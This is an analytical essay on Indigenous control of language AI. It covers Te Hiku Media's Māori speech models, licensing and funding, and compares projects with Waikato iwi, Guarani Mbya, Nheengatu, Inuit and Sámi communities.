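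In 2016 Jones started a project to interview native speakers in their nineties and show a transcript beside each interview. The few people who knew the language well enough to transcribe the interviews were already busy. A speech recogniser would help, but training one normally requires transcripts, which Te Hiku lacked. Its staff instead wrote sentences that covered the full range of Māori sounds and asked the public to record themselves reading them. Many learners who could not reliably transcribe an elder could still read a sentence aloud, and the staff already had the correct text for each recording.

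The 2018 campaign was part of a project called Kōrero Māori. Te Hiku contacted every Māori community group it could find, including performing arts groups and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings. In ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, 310 hours in all. That is more than fifty times the labelled speech available for Wardaman. Each recording lasted only a few seconds:

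310 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 200,000 = about 5.6 seconds

The prize was small, and contributors seem to have cared at least as much about who would hold the data. Te Mihinga Komene, an educator who recorded 4,000 phrases, told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the audio, which contributors would still own. Caleb Moses, a data scientist on the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have done it.

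The collection later grew to 505 hours, of which reviewers had checked 148 by 2022. Mahelona said 17% of the recordings were poor, giving wrong pronunciation as an example. Te Hiku used the campaign's data to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation, and reported 86% accuracy for its first recogniser.

Te Hiku trained its models on a machine that it had bought at half price and kept in a back room in Kaitaia. Graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, are expensive, so small organisations usually rent them from a cloud company. Because Te Hiku owned its processors, it could train without sending the recordings to anyone else, which is possession in OCAP's sense.

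Te Hiku has turned down several deals with outside firms that wanted to commercialise the data. Jones and Mahelona see such deals as a form of data colonialism. Te Hiku has also parted with data scientists who, in Jones's view, only wanted the data. But it does work with companies on its own terms, including Afed, a Māori-led education company that was building a pronunciation app. Jones and Mahelona also expect to need large technology firms eventually, because only those firms can put a Māori-speaking assistant on ordinary phones. Refusing to work with them protects the archive but limits how many people can use the technology.

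### What 92% accuracy measures

In September 2024, Jones said the recogniser was 92% accurate for te reo Māori (RNZ, *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools*, 2024). Its reported accuracy for bilingual speech, in which people move between Māori and English, is 82%. If accuracy here means 100% minus the word error rate, the model gets about 8 words in every 100 wrong in Māori and 18 in bilingual speech. Many New Zealanders mix the two languages when they use Māori, so the lower figure may be a better guide to how the tool performs in an ordinary interview.

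Te Hiku's own staff wrote the fullest technical description, *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024). It reports that the word error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the team moved to a newer type of model. The team measured this on Māori recordings that Te Hiku chose and labelled itself. A 10% error rate does not quite match 92% accuracy, but the difference may only reflect a later version.

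The published figures do not form a single series. An accuracy of 86% for the first recogniser would imply an error rate of 14%, about half the 27% that Leoni and colleagues start from, so the two numbers probably come from different tests. Scoop (2024) applied the 92% to transcription, pronunciation feedback and synthetic speech together, although no single measure covers all three. In December 2025, the Something for the People podcast episode *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025) gave the latest figure, which is vaguer, an accuracy of over 90% for the speech-to-text system.

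Te Hiku's benchmark has an advantage over an outsider's test because it was designed around the speech its community wants the model to handle. That mattered when the team tried to fix the recogniser, which tended to lose words after a second person began to speak and recover when the first speaker returned. Leoni and colleagues built a one-hour test from local radio news, in which presenters and interviewees alternate, and trained a new model partly on clips of different speakers joined together. The new model handled changes of speaker better and had a lower error rate.

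The new model had also become worse at transcribing Far North Māori. Native speakers there often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, but the spelling stays the same. Earlier models had learned to keep the *wh* spelling, but the new one sometimes spelled words as they sounded, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which means nothing in context. The engineers suspected the cause was the 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, since English words such as "happy" strengthen the link between the *h* sound and the letter *h*.

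Te Hiku held the model back because its language specialists would not accept one that misspelled the speech of the five iwi it was supposed to serve. They were prepared to tolerate another new fault, confusing *ko* with *kua*, because either word left a grammatical sentence. The engineers added about 90 hours from Kōrero Māori, which has many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. This fixed the misspellings and lowered the error rate further.

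Two or three language and data specialists at Te Hiku could stop the release of the earlier version, which a company that watched only the average error rate would probably have released. Nine of the eleven people working on data science at Te Hiku were Indigenous. In Schlager and Ostrom's scheme, the power to stop a release is a management right, and here the community's own staff use it on a technical question. The evidence comes from one episode that Te Hiku chose to publish, so it does not show whether the specialists could still stop a release when a funder's deadline is close.

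### The Kaitiakitanga License

Te Hiku sets out its rules for outsiders in the Kaitiakitanga License. It has written separate versions for Papa Reo, a language platform that other developers can use through an API; Kaituhi, a transcription website; and Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation. The versions share an introduction but differ on important points.

| Version | Main limits on users | Who is guardian of users' data |
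|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo API | No surveillance, tracking, building of Māori text or speech collections, or mining of Māori data | Whoever submitted it |
| Kaituhi | No building of Māori datasets or language models | Whoever uploaded it |
| Rongo | None listed; Te Hiku instead limits its own use to purposes that fit tikanga and help the language | Te Hiku, once the user chooses to share it |

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* opens by defining what Te Hiku protects: the data, the models derived from the data, and the tools built from both. This scope is broader than that of OCAP or CARE. Someone who had agreed to the licence would be bound by its terms even if they obtained only the model.

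According to the introduction, Te Hiku does not publish everything because most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so open access would mainly help people who already have those resources and would amount to further colonisation. This argument is as much practical as moral, since a large company with thousands of processors can do more with 310 hours of free Māori speech than a learner in Kaitaia can. The argument is weaker against giving learners free use of finished tools, and Te Hiku does offer Rongo and other tools to the public.

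Access to the API depends on whether an applicant's intentions fit with tikanga and Māori values. Te Hiku decides this, because another clause keeps it as the API's guardian. The licence does not define these values, and tikanga can differ between iwi and even between hapū. A company that wants to transcribe calls about Māori land, for example, could not tell from the text whether Te Hiku would approve. An Indigenous applicant may find the test easier to understand, and Te Hiku can adapt it to uses nobody foresaw. The licence also sets no time limit for decisions and provides no appeal. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) adds that the organisation's team is small and that Indigenous communities' requests come first.

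The prohibited uses are clearer. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora (collections of text or speech for training), mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty. The call-centre monitoring considered earlier would presumably count as surveillance. The ban on building corpora bars a developer from sending thousands of hours of Māori radio to the API, collecting the transcripts, and using them to train a competing recogniser, even if the developer never accesses Te Hiku's archive. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* treats this kind of use as a direct violation.

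Two clauses cover the material that users send in. An iwi that uploads an interview for transcription remains its kaitiaki, and may decide under its own tikanga whether Te Hiku can use the interview to improve the service. Commercial services often reserve that permission for themselves. Under the Rongo clause, recordings stay on the user's phone by default, but if a learner shares them, Te Hiku Media becomes kaitiaki of the recordings and may use them to train its pronunciation and speech models. The Rongo text does not mention any way to withdraw a recording afterwards.

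The licence is also "a living license", meaning that Te Hiku can change it. The Kaituhi version allows any changes Te Hiku sees fit to make, while the API version ties changes to a positive future for Māori and Indigenous peoples. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but users and contributors have no say in the new terms. Te Hiku separately promises that any benefit from the data will flow back to its source, but doesn't define "benefit". It says it reinvests benefits in its language mission, so contributors should expect better tools rather than payment.

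The licence's legal force depends on how someone obtained the data or model. According to Kukutai, everyone who wants to use the API must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for the prohibited purposes. Te Hiku could sue a signatory for breach of contract or, more cheaply, cut off access. Someone who took a leaked copy of the recordings would not have signed the agreement, so Te Hiku would have to rely on copyright. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

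No court appears to have ruled on the licence, and neither Kukutai nor the Pulitzer Center describes a case in which Te Hiku enforced it. In 2022, the Pulitzer Center reported doubts about whether the licence could be enforced. The lack of cases may mean that users comply, that Te Hiku settles problems privately, or that it does not know about violations. The licence has probably been most useful for letting Te Hiku turn applicants away before they receive anything they could misuse.

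Other organisations have been slow to adopt the Kaitiakitanga licence. Te Hiku holds the copyright in its wording, so they need permission even to reuse the text. According to the Pulitzer Center, no outside organisation had used the licence by April 2022. But the Service Innovation Lab, a New Zealand government team, says in an undated post, *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, that it had obtained permission to make the licence the default for cultural content that drew on Māori knowledge. The lab kept ordinary open licences for its software and put the Kaitiakitanga terms directly into images, reports and videos so that people would not lose track of them. The two accounts may differ because the lab's content was not language data.

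More recently, *Te reo Māori boosted by AI?* (Waatea News, 2025) reports that the University of Auckland and Te Hiku have begun a three-year project on a pronunciation coach, with Te Hiku's licence governing the language data. Communities elsewhere have based their own licences on Te Hiku's, and Te Hiku publishes a guide for those who want to do so.

### Borrowing recordings from RNZ

Te Hiku's archive is strongest on the Far North. To build a recogniser that understands other dialects, Te Hiku needed other people's recordings, and this time it was the one asking for access. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, had decades of suitable radio recordings. Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, the national audiovisual archive, looks after RNZ's older material and has the world's largest body of historical recordings in te reo Māori.

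RNZ and Te Hiku signed an agreement in principle in December 2023. Ngā Taonga then consulted iwi, through an online meeting and direct conversations, before the three organisations settled their conditions. RNZ announced these in September 2024:

- Nobody makes money from access to the recordings.
- Ngā Taonga supplies only material that has already been on air and carries no restrictions.
- Nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed.
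- A review checks whether the tools handle dialects better and transcribe accurately, particularly names that are no longer in use.

The first batch came from *He Rerenga Kōrero*, a collection already open to the public. RNZ had more than sixty content-sharing arrangements with other organisations, but this was the first time it had opened its archive to develop AI tools. In return, it planned to use the Papa Reo API in its own work, which should make its archive easier to search.

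The conditions are more specific than anything in the Kaitiakitanga License, and they cover several decisions in developing a model, from the choice of recordings to the quality of the result. The limit to broadcast material reduces the risk that an elder's private story ends up in a training set, but it doesn't settle the question of consent, because the speakers agreed only to a broadcast. The ban on other reuse should also prevent Te Hiku from using the recordings to build a synthetic voice unless the parties agree.

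The condition on money is harder to interpret. The English text rules out financial gain "from the access to the recordings", while the Māori text more broadly rules out receiving money from the project. If Te Hiku charged a company for an API that RNZ's recordings had made more accurate, the English text might allow the fee, because the company would never have access to the recordings themselves. The Māori text more plausibly forbids it. The long argument over the Treaty of Waitangi suggests that parties who write a model agreement in two languages should decide in advance which text prevails.

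The agreement also falls short of co-governance by iwi. They were consulted before any recordings were handed over, but after RNZ and Te Hiku had agreed in principle, and the three organisations made the final decision. The announcement gives iwi no right to refuse, and sets no date for the review and no consequence if the tools perform badly. Iwi were still consulted earlier than in most language projects, where people whose relatives appear in an archive hear about a model after its release, if at all. The agreement shows that an archive can attach conditions of this kind to recordings without new legislation.

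### A spectrum claim and $13 million from the state

The Treaty claim that helped fund Te Hiku's speech recognition followed earlier claims over radio spectrum, the frequencies that broadcasters and phone networks use. The New Zealand Māori Council lodged one of these, Wai 150, in 1990. The Waitangi Tribunal found that iwi had a "prior interest" in the spectrum when the Crown auctioned FM frequencies, according to Te Huarahi Tika Trust's *WAI2224 Claim*. Claimants raised the issue again as the government sold frequencies for each new generation of mobile phones.

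The government refused to allocate any 4G spectrum to Māori and offered a $30 million technology fund, later called Ka Hao, as a concession (Waatea News, 2022). The Council's co-chair, Maanu Paul, said the fund did not resolve who owned the spectrum (Waatea News, *Fund no substitute for spectrum*, 2014). Te Hiku received a Ka Hao grant in 2017–18 and used it to develop the first speech recogniser for te reo Māori.

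The claim therefore funded the research only indirectly. No settlement entitled Te Hiku to the money. Ministers created the fund to avoid giving claimants what they had asked for, and Te Hiku had to win a grant from it. Even so, pressure from the unresolved claim led to money for language technology that ordinary research funds might not have provided. By 2022 the fund still had $17.8 million, more than half of the original amount.

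A later agreement gave Māori more lasting control. In June 2023 the government transferred the unspent money and long-term management rights over a block of spectrum to the Interim Māori Spectrum Commission, according to Te Puni Kōkiri's *Strengthening Māori aspirations in radio spectrum* (2023). Waatea News reported in 2022 that the agreement also included $32 million for the new Māori spectrum body's first five years and $25 million to invest in a business. With its own spectrum and capital, such a body could in principle support language technology without asking a minister each time, though it is not obliged to support speech models.

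Te Hiku's largest grant came from the ordinary science budget. In October 2019 the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) awarded $13 million for Papa Reo, as Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reported. The money runs for seven years from 2020:

$13 million ÷ 7 years = about $1.9 million a year

The grant came from a $49 million programme that supports four projects until 2027, according to MBIE's *Data Science platform*. Papa Reo was the only one not led by a university. Its partners included Mozilla, speech researchers at Cambridge, and Dragonfly Data Science, a Wellington firm that had worked on the first recogniser. Papa Reo was also meant to cover New Zealand English and Pacific languages. A Cook Islands researcher used Māori data as a base to train a first model for that country's language, which reached about 70% accuracy with only tens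 of hours of recordings.

State funding can come with conditions. MBIE's *Strategic Science Investment*, a template contract for these data science programmes, has schedules for managing intellectual property and data, so the Crown is a party to the terms that cover both. Public funders often prefer open results, but Te Hiku has kept its stated policy of not releasing Māori data openly.

It is unclear what will replace the grant when it ends in 2027. MBIE's *A new funding strategy for the science system* promises that existing contracts will continue, but leaves decisions about new platforms or further investment to a new funding body from 2026. The ministry does not appear to have announced a successor for Papa Reo. MBIE's *Science Investment Plan 2026* includes a transition fund for 2027, but Te Hiku is not guaranteed any of it.

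The government has directed its newer AI funding to other fields. In December 2025 it shortlisted five concepts for a national AI research platform worth up to $70 million over seven years, according to MBIE's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform* (2025). They cover AI assistants, the creative industries, autonomous machines, farming and similar fields. None is led by Te Hiku or is mainly about Māori language.

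Smaller grants fill part of the gap. MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika Smart Ideas* records $999,999 over two years from October 2023 for using Māori language tools in climate change work. University of Auckland's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025) reports $1 million over three years for the pronunciation project, but the university and Te Hiku are both working on it. Neither grant comes close to replacing $1.9 million a year.

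The radio station also relies on the state. Te Māngai Pāho, the Māori broadcasting agency, lists up to $850,000 for Te Hiku's regional news service. It funds 21 iwi stations, and Jones chairs their national network. In 2026 the network considered going to court over possible cuts, according to The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho’s vision for Māori news*. An extra $48 million for Māori media in that year's budget eased the pressure, but Waatea News still lost a $1 million-a-year news contract. Cuts to radio would eventually affect the models too, because each day's broadcasts add new speech to the archive.

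### Which decisions Te Hiku controls

Te Hiku holds more of the rights over its model than any of the settlement boards hold over a river. It most closely resembles Schlager and Ostrom's proprietor, although its own principles and trustees, rather than a statute, prevent it from selling.

| Decision | Who makes it | What weakens Te Hiku's control |
|---|---|---|
| Which recordings go into training | Te Hiku | Material from RNZ comes with conditions |
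| When a model is ready | Te Hiku's language specialists and engineers | Little, apart from limited staff and money |
| Who may use the API | Te Hiku | It may not learn about misuse |
| Who holds the weights | Te Hiku | Rongo runs on users' phones |
| How much work to do each year | Te Hiku, within its budget | Mostly state grants |
| Whether others may train on Māori speech | Nobody, for recordings already online | Te Hiku has no power over them |

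The Rongo app processes speech on the phone, so learners can practise without sending recordings to anyone. But each phone presumably has to hold a copy of the pronunciation model, which a skilled user might extract. An API would protect the model's weights better, but it would give learners less privacy because they would have to send their recordings to a server.

Suppliers also have some influence. Te Hiku's first recogniser used Mozilla's software, and its later one uses Nvidia's version of the Conformer speech model. A supplier could stop updating its software or charge more for the next machine, but it could not easily switch off a model that already runs in Kaitaia. The government's influence is similarly limited. Te Hiku would keep its archive, weights and computer if government grants ended, but it would lose the staff who maintain them. The damage would be gradual, whereas a company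 that rents its model from an overseas provider can lose access overnight.

Te Hiku also controls only its own collection. Holding an archive lets a community build a better model than outsiders can, but it doesn't stop them from building one. OpenAI trained Whisper partly on Māori speech without needing anything from Te Hiku, which has tested the model and calls it another case of colonisation.

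Other communities would find some of this hard to copy. Māori are about 17% of New Zealand's population, with enough language learners to record 310 hours of speech in ten days and enough data scientists for Te Hiku to hire a few. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises a network on Indigenous AI, told the Pulitzer Center that most communities are too small to have these advantages. Te Hiku also had twenty years of broadcasts and local trust before it trained any models.

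Te Hiku's mandate also comes from a narrower group than its data. Elders of five iwi approved its direction, and trustees of those iwi oversee it, but people from around the country contributed to Kōrero Māori. A contributor from another iwi who disliked one of Te Hiku's licensing decisions would have no obvious vote on it. Te Hiku's arrangement for broadcasting is different. Its Whare Kōrero app, released in 2021, brings the iwi stations together, and each station keeps full control over its own material. A shared speech model could not be divided as neatly, because training combines the recordings into weights that cannot be separated by station.

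## Projects built by universities, companies and governments with communities

Te Hiku Media belongs to the iwi whose speech it first set out to record. More often, a university, company or government builds the system and the community supplies the language. The projects below differ in who started them, who holds the data and model weights, and who can say no. It matters most whether anyone has actually said no, because until then it is hard to tell whether the builder would honour a refusal.

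### A synthetic voice for Waikato-Maniapoto

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, wanted young people in the region to grow up hearing a synthetic voice in their own dialect. Te Hiku had already built a Māori voice, but it sounds distinctly northern. The question in the project's original outline, the University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, is what would happen if the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto wanted a voice of their own. The project therefore began with a researcher from the region rather than a request from an iwi organisation.

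Google paid for much of the work. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), the company offered Keegan an unsolicited award, without restrictions, for "Protocols for responsible Māori language technologies". The university has not disclosed the amount. According to a May 2026 IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, Google claimed no ownership stake, and the grant allowed Keegan to pay the speaker fairly.

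The speaker is Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and language mentor. She first recorded 4.5 hours of passages from books, then read sentences and rare words from a list supplied by Keegan's brother Peter, a Māori linguist. The cleaned recordings came to 7 hours and 45 minutes. Vowel length changes meaning in Māori (*keke* is a cake and *kēkē* an armpit), so Kingsley Eng, Keegan's master's student, converted the text into speech sounds before training. Eng tried three open-source systems and chose Piper, which can run offline on a local machine.

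The Waikato synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, which usually means that a listener or speech recogniser transcribing the voice got about 7 words in 100 wrong. Its words are therefore easy to make out, but a voice in the wrong dialect could score just as well.

Keegan and Eng also asked 68 fluent speakers to say which clips were human and which were synthetic. They were right 65% of the time, when guessing alone would give about 50%. Listeners would get the same result if they could tell the difference in 30% of cases and guessed in the rest:

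30% + (70% × 50%) = 65%

A few of Katipa's relatives were among the listeners who chose wrongly. A voice that can fool the speaker's family could also be used to impersonate her, so it matters a great deal who may run the model.

Keegan's accounts leave the legal position unclear. In 1News' *What is real?* (2025), he said that under Pākehā (European New Zealand) law a speaker gives up the right to the voice, but in the IEEE Spectrum article the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules. In both, Keegan prefers to ask who its kaitiaki should be. He regards the voice as a treasure handed down through Katipa's ancestors, which gives her whānau (extended family), hapū and iwi a say in its use.

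Keegan wants Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi to which Katipa belongs, to hold guardianship rather than the university. He told 1News in September 2025 that discussions about this were not finished. The voice was still in testing in February 2026, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’*, and in May Keegan was still talking to the iwi. No public report since then describes an agreement or its terms.

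For now, Keegan's team decides who gets the model, and it has chosen not to release it publicly. The three iwi can refuse a use only as long as the university keeps treating their agreement as necessary. The iwi are well placed to take over these decisions because all three already appoint members to the Waikato River Authority, though the Authority deals only with the river.

An agreement would have to settle at least three practical matters. The first is funding, because Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, has donated hosting and computing power for only a year. The second is whether Katipa could refuse a use that the iwi had approved. Keegan talks about protecting the voice more for Katipa's descendants than for Katipa herself, which leaves this open. The third is what the voice may say. The tool can already take a spoken question, pass it through other systems, including AI, and read out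 the answer in Māori. Keegan has criticised ChatGPT for giving a single answer where Māori accept several, for instance on which stars mark the new year. Without a rule about content, the tool could read out the same kind of answer in a Waikato accent.

### Guarani Mbya: the community that said no

About 1,500 people live in Tenondé Porã, on the outskirts of São Paulo. Their main language is Guarani Mbya, which about 6,000 people in Brazil speak. Researchers from IBM and the University of São Paulo began contacting Indigenous groups in 2022. After several meetings, the community invited them to work with its high school students (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024, *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages*).

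The project involved about 30 students, who spoke Guarani Mbya fluently but had difficulty writing it because their first schooling was in Portuguese, according to The Brazilian Report (2023). In 14 workshops, the students tried out a dictionary, a word predictor and a translator. The researchers made the translator by fine-tuning a German-English one on dictionaries, schoolbooks and folk tales, mostly from the linguist Robert Dooley's collection. They began with a version that worked badly, to show the students that experts can fail too.

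After about four months, the community said it was worried about exposing its language and culture to the internet. It asked the researchers to suspend their work while it decided what to do, and they did. This is the pause that Tanner and Kerry describe, as noted earlier. Finbow, Storto and colleagues (2026) report in *Processos e Produtos do Projeto “Processamento Ético de Línguas Indígenas”* that the team has since ended the project at the request of community leaders and discarded the translator.

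The leaders were uncomfortable with machine translation of their language. Finbow and colleagues, who worked on the project, attribute this partly to the general alarm about AI after the launch of ChatGPT. They also think the leaders feared that someone might hack the technology and spread religious or political material that the community wanted to protect. Both explanations are the team's interpretation, not the community's own statement. Bruna Franchetto, who reviewed the article for the journal, asked whether only the leaders had objected and what troubled them. The published version addresses only the second question. The other reviewer, Evandro Bonfim, suggested that secrecy is part of how many Indigenous peoples understand language.

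Privacy may have been a further reason. Some students told the researchers that they used Guarani Mbya as a code to talk privately in the public forums of Free Fire, an online game. A good translator would let everyone else read those messages. Adults might have had a similar concern, since the local Guarani community had recently clashed with riot police during a protest over land rights.

The community had a real veto: it said no, and the researchers withdrew the tool. But that veto seems to have rested on the researchers' ethics and the community's control over its school, not on a contract. Finbow and colleagues mention signed agreements with speakers of two other languages but none with Tenondé Porã. Stopping was also fairly easy because the team had not released its data or models, even to other AI researchers, and no customers depended on the tool. A company with a popular product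 would have had much more to lose by agreeing to withdraw it.

The veto applied to one team's tool, but the published books used to build it remained available. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) reports tests of Guarani Mbya translators fine-tuned from Meta's NLLB model. When translating from Portuguese, they averaged 43.4 on the paper's quality score, compared with 69.1 for translators into Nheengatu. These results show the translation quality that anyone with the same books could achieve. They are not evidence that anyone ignored the community's request, because the researchers may have trained the models before the community objected.

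The decision also had a downside for some of the people it was meant to protect. Pinhanez and colleagues say that several students had become interested in using computers to write better in their own language, or in learning to program. Tanner and Kerry are right that, more generally, keeping a language out of digital systems deprives its speakers of useful translation and editing tools. But Tenondé Porã had received high-speed internet only a year before the project and was still debating which websites and apps to allow, so it had good reason to postpone a decision that it couldn't easily reverse.

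### Nheengatu: who asked for the tool?

The team turned to Nheengatu, which about 20,000 people speak in the Amazon and north-eastern Brazil. Accounts of how this began do not quite match. Finbow and colleagues write at one point that two Baré communities on the upper Rio Negro requested the translator. Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) write that the team chose Nheengatu because of the available data, the linguists already at the university and existing translation projects led by Indigenous people. According to the project's website, Yẽgatu Digital, the two communities volunteered for a pilot during a visit in 2024.

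The order of events suggests that the researchers started the collaboration. They were already building early translators in 2023, while talking to various Nheengatu leaders. In April 2024 the assembly of a local organisation approved a possible partnership and allowed the researchers to enter Indigenous land. In September they visited the two communities with the support of FOIRN, the federation of Indigenous organisations of the Rio Negro. In one community they showed a video of the writing assistant, and most of the 15 or so people present agreed that the school could try it. The communities chose to take part, but their choice was whether to adopt an existing tool.

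Leaders and teachers at the first community agreed to weekly workshops on condition that the project supplied the infrastructure. The university, FOIRN and both communities signed an agreement in May 2025, and in July the team installed a digital classroom in each school, with 20 tablets, two laptops, satellite internet and solar panels. A private donor paid for the equipment, with the approval of FOIRN and the university. According to Yẽgatu Digital, a community member runs each classroom with financial support from the university's AI centre.

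This equipment is a substantial benefit to a village where electricity is scarce, which makes the communities' agreement harder to interpret. Their main concern was that fast internet was drawing young people towards Portuguese. Pinhanez (2025) shares this concern in *Designing a writing assistant for the Nheengatu Language* and argues that the near-exclusive use of Portuguese online threatens bilingual education. But if refusing the writing assistant had also meant losing the tablets and solar panels, some people might have accepted a tool they did not much want. An agreement that provided the equipment either way would show more clearly whether they wanted the assistant.

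On paper, the communities have strong rights. Finbow and colleagues say that the tools belong to the communities of speakers, who will also decide on access and use. Teachers have used what Schlager and Ostrom call management rights by correcting meanings in the dictionary and choosing words that the software should filter in a school. The project also had to adapt its tools to the spelling used on the Rio Negro.

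Ownership is less certain because "the communities of speakers" is a broad description. The two partner communities together have about 120 families, but many other people speak Nheengatu, including some who are reviving it elsewhere in the Amazon. If an outside company asked to license the translator, the two villages and FOIRN could reasonably answer for the Rio Negro, but not for all speakers. IBM Research also built the writing assistants, so ownership would give the communities more practical control if they held a working copy of the weights.

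People from Itaóca Tupi and Barigui, two villages on the São Paulo coast, attended the first meeting with the Guarani Mbya and asked for help with their own language, Guarani Nhandewa, which has only three speakers left in the villages, all over 60. The researchers and the villages' leaders and teachers held a series of meetings and agreed on language workshops, children's games and teaching materials, without any AI. This is the best example in the Brazilian work of a community shaping a project from the start, perhaps because the team had no finished prototype to offer.

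Old Tupi, spoken along much of the Brazilian coast in the sixteenth century, has no communities of native speakers to consult, and the old texts are in the public domain. The researchers therefore decided to build working software first and adapt it to particular groups later. However, peoples such as the Potiguara are reviving the language and would have good reason to want a say before people treat a chatbot's output as the standard for correct Old Tupi.

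### Companies and their official partners

Large technology companies usually deal with an official body instead of a village or a school. Companies working on Inuktut, the collective name for the Inuit dialects of Canada, chose different bodies. Microsoft worked with the Government of Nunavut to add Inuktitut to its translator in January 2021, and announced the related Inuinnaqtun in February 2022. Google added Inuktut in October 2024 after working with Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami (ITK), the national organisation that represents Inuit in Canada. Tanner and Kerry report that Meta has also announced a partnership with the Nunavut government on Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun.

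The Government of Nunavut and ITK have different mandates. All residents of the territory elect the government, so it is not an Inuit organisation, although most residents are Inuit. Its authority ends at the territory's borders. ITK speaks for Inuit in all four of their regions in Canada, which differ in dialect and spelling, but it cannot make laws. A company that chooses one partner over the other is therefore choosing who represents the language, even if it sees the decision as technical.

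Both bodies can help shape a translator. Google's version, for instance, handles Inuktut in syllabics and in Roman letters, and ITK had already spent years developing a common Roman spelling. Either body could also refuse to cooperate, but the companies hold the model weights and run the services, and they could continue without a partner by using public text. Nunavut's legislature publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English, and Canada's National Research Council turned them into more than a million pairs of matching sentences. A government creates more training data whenever it uses Inuktut in public, and a parliament can't reasonably keep its debates secret to protect a language.

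For *IKTRACE*, Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026) worked with a heritage society and the community of Iqaluktuuttiaq (Cambridge Bay) in Nunavut. Inuit partners said that Indigenous data sovereignty includes language, and they wanted ownership and control of Inuinnaqtun and its terms. They also wanted proper credit, for example when an elder coins a new word, which a machine translation model trained on millions of sentences has no way to give.

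Inuit participants defined the categories that the project's software uses to find Indigenous knowledge in 417 public documents about the Arctic. But so far, only academics who work closely with Indigenous communities have checked whether passages belong in those categories. The team has left validation by the communities to a later stage.

Azin and colleagues also mention the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents related languages in Canada. The project bans unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it. Such a demand can get data removed from a public repository, but not from the copies and models that people have already made. Tenondé Porã's objection was more effective because it came before any release.

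New Zealand has a similar arrangement between a company and a national body. Tukaki (2026) reports in *#tereo* that Google has worked with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the state's Māori Language Commission, to make Google Maps pronounce Māori place names more accurately. Pronunciation varies by iwi. For example, *whakarongo* ("listen") is *whakaroko* for Ngāi Tahu in the South Island and *whakarono* for Tūhoe. The people of a place are better judges of how to say its name than a national commission, even if the commission can certify a standard pronunciation.

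Some Māori are comfortable working with large companies. Microsoft's *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices* (2024) describes a virtual *kuia* (elderly woman) that Walker designed to share local knowledge in the warm, slightly cheeky manner of a woman who had taught him during her life. The article also features a participant who disagrees with people who worry about big global models. Microsoft published the article on its own site and was unlikely to feature a strong critic. Still, a community body that refuses such work may be refusing on behalf of people who want it.

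### Sámi texts and large language models

The Sámi community has welcomed one kind of language technology but objected to another. Two groups at the university in Tromsø, Divvun and Giellatekno, use Norwegian government funding to build spellcheckers, predictive text and machine translation for the Sámi languages. Tanner and Kerry credit native speakers with developing the project and call it a crucial tool for people in Sápmi (the Sámi homeland), Greenland and the Faroe Islands. Divvun began under Norway's Sámi Parliament before moving to the university.

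Most of these tools rely on grammar rules that linguists write by hand. These rule-based tools need far less text than a neural model, and a linguist can find and correct the rule behind a mistake. The groups also keep a large collection of Sámi texts, which carries the names of both the university and the Sámi Parliament. Some of it is open to everyone, but access to the rest is restricted because authors and publishers hold the copyright.

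Large language models made this collection valuable to other people. In 2024, Linda Wiechetek and colleagues from the Tromsø groups objected to developers training models on whatever Indigenous text they can find online. They argued that this ignores copyright and that Sámi text on the web often doesn't follow current written norms. The developers usually can't read the languages, so they don't notice errors in the training text or the model's output. Machine-written text then spreads online and ends up in the next round of training.

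Other researchers reasonably reply that Sámi speakers will otherwise have to use AI in Norwegian, Swedish or English. Computer scientists at the same university have compiled Sámi text from the web to train language models for this reason. Both groups want to help Sámi speakers, but they disagree about whether a poor model is better than none. The answer depends on how the model is used. A weak Sámi chatbot may be harmless as a toy, but it could do real damage if schools treated its spelling as correct.

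An author who let linguists use a novel to test a spellchecker did not necessarily agree to its use in training a model that can write novels. Because access to the collection is restricted, its keepers can refuse new uses like this, though they cannot do so for text that is already on the open web. The Sámi Parliament has an obvious claim to take part in the decision about restricted texts.

### When the builder is Indigenous but the language is someone else's

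Some developers are Indigenous but work on other peoples' languages. Michael Running Wolf, who has criticised companies for taking Indigenous data, co-founded First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR) at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. FLAIR is working on speech recognition for Indigenous languages across North America.

BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* reports on an Indigenous AI gathering at Mila in July 2026. Participants in a seven-week training programme presented systems that would run locally and keep data inside the communities using them. The systems included a dental app that stored health data locally and a platform for teachers. Running Wolf told the audience that Indigenous people who work in AI should not have to contort themselves to fit the industry.

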